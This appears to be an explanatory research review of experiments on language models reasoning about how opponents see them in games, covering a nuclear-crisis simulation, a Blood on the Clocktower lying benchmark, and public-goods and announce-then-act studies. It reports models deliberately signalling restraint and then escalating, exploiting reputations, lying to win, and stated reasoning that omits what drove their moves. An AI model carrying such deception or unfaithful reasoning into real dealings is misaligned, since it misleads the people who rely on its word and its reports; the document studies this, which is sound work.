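On every turn, each model first assessed the situation, its opponent's credibility and its own judgment. It then forecast the opponent's next action. Finally, it chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides acted at the same time. They chose from a 30-step ladder that ran from surrender through diplomatic and conventional moves to all-out nuclear war. The steps had values from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only their descriptions. The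 models remembered recent turns best, except that major betrayals did not fade. Occasionally an accident made an action more extreme, and only the side that had taken the action knew it was an accident.

| Model | Wins and losses, no deadline | Wins and losses, deadline | Average forecast error | Opponents' ratings of "highly credible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 85 | 51% |
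| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 97 | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 149 | 21% |

Claude's play depended on its reputation. At low stakes its actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but once the crisis turned nuclear, it usually went further than it had announced. Payne (2026), in *Shall we play a game?*, quotes its reasoning at one such moment: "They likely expect continued restraint based on my previous responses". Claude then explained that a sudden escalation would exploit this mistake. Claude was expressing a clear second-order belief. It thought its past behaviour had led the opponent to expect restraint, so it chose to escalate.

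Gemini also wrote about its image in one game: "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait." Its opponents found it hard to trust, but this did not help it much, since it won only four of its twelve games against the other models.

Such reasoning can go wrong. When Claude repeatedly went further than it had signaled, GPT-5.2 put this down to "poor self-calibration", as if Claude had trouble controlling its own actions. Payne thinks GPT-5.2 was projecting its own preference for consistency onto an opponent that was deliberately misleading it. GPT-5.2's forecasts were nearly as accurate as Claude's on average, but it underestimated aggression and lost every game without a deadline.

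In games with a deadline, opponents had learned to expect restraint from GPT-5.2, and they were wrong. In one game against Gemini, it signalled a 350 and acted at 80, then on the next turn signalled and chose a 725, a wide nuclear campaign. An accident raised this to all-out war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, partly because GPT-5.2 so often failed to follow through. Payne describes GPT-5.2 as exploiting its reputation for bluffing. But its last signal was true, and its quoted reasoning for the strike discusses military targets and the deadline and doesn't mention what Gemini expected. GPT-5.2 may have benefited from its reputation without planning to.

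Payne calls the models' assessments of each other unprompted. Their content was unprompted, but the simulation required the models to assess their opponents and themselves before acting. The assessments show that models can produce second-order reasoning when a task calls for it, but they are weaker evidence of how often models would do so otherwise.

In this reasoning, the models also usually identified themselves as the leaders they were playing. Gemini wrote, "I know when I am performing for the cameras", although there were no cameras. Claude expressed concern about its position as a declining hegemon. The models reasoned in detail about how others saw them, but they did so as players in the game, much as a human might, rather than as AIs.

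### Keeping suspicion off the Demon

Unlike the sides in the crisis game, most players in Blood on the Clocktower, a party game similar to Werewolf, do not know who their enemies are. Only a small evil team, led by the Demon, knows who its members are. The good players use clues from their special roles to find the Demon, and they must vote to execute it before it kills them all. An evil player's safety therefore depends on what the others believe about that player.

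For *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran 386 games in which copies of one model played the good team and copies of another played the evil team. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, rated about 430 points above Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which corresponds to winning about 92% of games between the two.

In one game, Astra's Demon pretended to be the Investigator, a good role that receives clues about who is evil. A teammate privately suggested that the Demon accuse him, because he was "expendable" and a good player whose role reveals the identity of executed players could then confirm the accusation. The Demon accused him, the village executed him, and the good player announced that the teammate had been evil. The village concluded that the Demon's clues were real and trusted it for the rest of the game, which evil won.

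The teammate's plan works only by influencing what other players believe. He predicted what evidence they would find and what they would conclude from it about the Demon, and he judged that this would be worth his own death. Because he wrote this down beforehand and a good player then drew the conclusion he had predicted, the reasoning is unlikely to be an explanation added afterwards.

In another game, an evil player planned around what the village would believe after a successful vote. The good players had correctly identified Jules as the Demon. The evil player, who could become the new Demon if he died, joined the attack on him and proposed that if the game continued after his execution, the village should execute Harper next. Killing the Demon normally ends the game, so players would take its continuing as proof that Jules had been innocent. She had noted privately that the village "wouldn't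 have any way to know" that she had taken over. Harper, who claimed to be the Saint and really was, called the proposal a fair deal, although executing the Saint hands victory to evil.

Patel chose these games because they were impressive, so they don't show how often models plan this well. The ratings combine good and evil play, so a model could also gain points by remembering clues or by reasoning better as a good player. Evil teammates were copies of the same model, which may have helped them follow each other's schemes.

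None of the reasoning Patel quotes depends on the players being AIs. A human evil player could have made both plans word for word.

### Telling a model whom it is playing

To test whether knowing it is an AI changes how a model plays, researchers can keep the game the same and change what they tell the model about its opponents. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) does this with a guessing game. Every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If people guess at random, the average is 50 and the best guess is 33. If everyone guesses 33, the best guess is 22, and repeating this reasoning leads to 0, the equilibrium.

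Kim asked 28 models for a guess against humans, against other AI models, and against AI models "like you", 50 times each. In 21 of the models, the guesses depended on the opponent, with a median of 20 against humans and 0 against either kind of AI. Kim calls this self-awareness, because a model that treats opponents "like you" differently must be modelling itself.

But the big drop in guesses is between human and AI opponents, and it can be explained by a belief about those opponents alone. A person who thinks computers play perfectly would also guess lower against them. The difference between guesses against other AIs and against AIs "like you" is a better test of self-knowledge, and it was small. The average drop was about 1 point, and the median didn't change in 13 of the 21 models. Most of those 13 already had a median of 0, the lowest possible guess, so the test could not have detected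 a difference in their typical guess.

Guessing 0 may not be good play. The 21 models' average guess against other AIs was 5.4, and two-thirds of that is 3.6. In a contest among them, a model guessing 4 would beat those guessing 0, which overestimated how rational their opponents would be. Each model only answered a question about how it would play, so no games took place.

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, used a game with real payoffs, in which knowing that your opponent is a copy of you could be worth something. Two players receive 10 points per round for 20 rounds and can put any number of them into a shared pot. The pot grows by 60% and the players split it equally. Each player's gain per round is

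(10 − own contribution) + 1.6 × (total contributions) / 2.

If the other player's contribution is fixed, each point a player contributes returns 0.8 points to that player, so a selfish player should contribute nothing. If the other player is a copy that will choose the same number, each point returns 1.6, and both should contribute everything. A selfish model that recognised itself and reasoned this way would contribute more.

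The researchers told each model either that it was playing "another AI agent" or that it was playing a model with its own name. The second claim was false, because GPT-4o was playing Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 was playing Qwen3. Some models were told to seek the common good and others to maximise their own points. In a second version, the researchers reworded the instructions, stopped reminding the models of the opponent's name every round, and no longer asked for their reasoning. The table shows the change in average contribution when a model was told it was playing itself.

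| Model | Both seek common good | Same, second version | Both selfish | Same, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | −0.5 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +3.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 | −1.1 | +0.4 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | −0.1 | +2.6 | −0.6 |

The name clearly affected play in the first version. The selfish models moved toward the play that makes sense against a copy. But the models seeking the common good became less generous, although they had even more reason to cooperate with a copy. In the second version, most of the effects nearly disappeared and some changed direction. If the models had a stable understanding of what it means to face themselves, their play should not depend so much on wording and reminders.

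It is also unclear whether the models recognised themselves. The experiment compared a named opponent with an unnamed one, so naming any model might have produced the same effect. Telling GPT-4o that it faced Claude would have tested this. Claude Sonnet 4 once wrote that since its opponent was "Claude Sonnet 4", it must be playing "another AI", and it gave no sign of recognising the name as its own.

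In a further test, four real copies of each model played together. When instructed to seek the common good, Claude Sonnet 4 gave as much as 2.5 points more if it knew it was playing itself, the opposite of the effect in the two-player games. Long and Teplica found significant differences in 7 of the 12 conditions. A model's beliefs about its opponent's identity can therefore change its play, but no one can yet predict how. No experiment has separated the effect of a model's knowledge of its own nature from the effect of its beliefs about the opponent.

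### People react to the label more consistently

The clearest effects of a player's identity as an AI are on the people playing with it. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against GPT-5.2 or another person. When they could exchange messages, they cooperated with the AI as much as with a person, but their most common strategy was unconditional cooperation with the AI and tit-for-tat with a person. GPT-5.2 played much the same way in every condition.

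A player can gain by defecting against someone who cooperates unconditionally, but will suffer for defecting against someone who plays tit-for-tat. A model that knew people saw it as an AI could have taken advantage of this. GPT-5.2 did not, either because it did not infer that it could or because its training or instructions made it cooperate anyway.

*Descriptions of artificial opponents shape human competitive behaviour* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,033 pairs of players that separated what people believed about their opponent from who the opponent was. Participants competed over prices for 30 rounds against a person, an AI trained to imitate people, or an AI trained to play optimally, and received different information about which opponents were possible. Mentioning a human opponent and mentioning an optimising machine pushed prices in opposite directions, regardless of the actual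 opponent.

This supports the earlier argument that what matters is what others believe a player is, whether or not they are right. A language model that knows it is an AI can make a reasonable first guess at how its opponents see it when they know this too. It would still have to learn what people expect of an AI, and the two experiments suggest that this varies with the game and the description.

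### Do the stated reasons drive the moves?

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in groups of five players, some made up of copies of one model and others mixed. The groups played six games for ten rounds each. In each round, every player wrote a private plan, announced a move and then chose its actual move. The study counted a broken announcement as premeditated if the player's private plan already differed from the announcement.

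The models broke their word far more often in some games than in others. Claude Opus 4.6 never did so in one game but did so 62% of the time in another. Where models broke their word most, they had planned to do so in over 90% of cases, so their private plans predicted their moves much better than their public announcements did. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone loses unless one player makes a sacrifice. It had planned only 4.5% of its broken announcements in that game.

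A model's private plan might predict its move without causing it. Shi and colleagues point out that the plan is also text the model generates, and may not reflect the process that produces its choice. A single tendency could lead the model both to write "I will defect" and to defect.

Two of the earlier results show that the link between a model's stated reasoning and its moves can fail. Long and Teplica's models changed their contributions when they thought they faced themselves, but seldom mentioned this in their reasoning, so their stated reasons left out something that influenced their moves. In Payne's simulation, the models sometimes wrote a warning in their reasoning and then ignored it. Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and escalated to a strategic nuclear threat on the same turn. Before one of GPT-5.2's attacks, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's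 empty threats might hide a real strike, then predicted another threat.

A direct test would change only the written reasoning. If researchers replaced "they expect restraint" with "they expect an attack" in Claude's notes and its action changed, the belief would be part of the cause. None of these studies tried this. The best evidence that the reasoning matters comes from plans like the one to sacrifice the Demon's teammate, which several players carried out after one of them had explained it. The others could have learned of the plan only from his message, so the stated reasoning almost certainly influenced the Demon's move.

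### Does the reasoning improve results?

Models that write more about their opponents' beliefs don't reliably do better. Claude reasoned this way and won all its open-ended crisis games, but lost most of the games with a deadline. Astra's rise in Blood on the Clocktower is more encouraging, because deceiving well is a large part of that game, but Astra is also better than older models at many other things.

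Successful deception may also gain a model nothing. In *Four Bridges*, the informed agent ended up alone in a room with food in 91% of runs, and the rate was similar for agents that lied and agents that were honest. In one of Shi and colleagues' games, diners split a restaurant bill and each can order a cheap or an expensive meal. Llama and GPT-5.2 both broke almost all their announcements. Llama's copies announced expensive meals but ordered cheap ones, and earned 2.99 points each per round. GPT-5.2's copies announced cheap meals but ordered expensive ones, and earned 2.00.

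When Shi and colleagues mixed different models, some treated announcements as commitments and others as empty talk. The two groups earned different amounts from the first round on, and the gap was still there after ten rounds. The models saw every announcement, action and payoff, and rated one another's trustworthiness after each round, but they did not learn enough about how others read their announcements to close the gap.

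Duffy and colleagues' harness would make a better test affordable, because it can replay a single turn of Diplomacy many times, and 120 replays with a small model cost less than $10. Before choosing France's orders, the model could write down what England expects of France in one version, and write an equally long note about the board in another. In a third version, researchers could tell the model that England knows France is played by an AI. Comparing the orders and their success would show whether thinking about how it is seen helps the model, and whether knowing that it is an AI adds anything.
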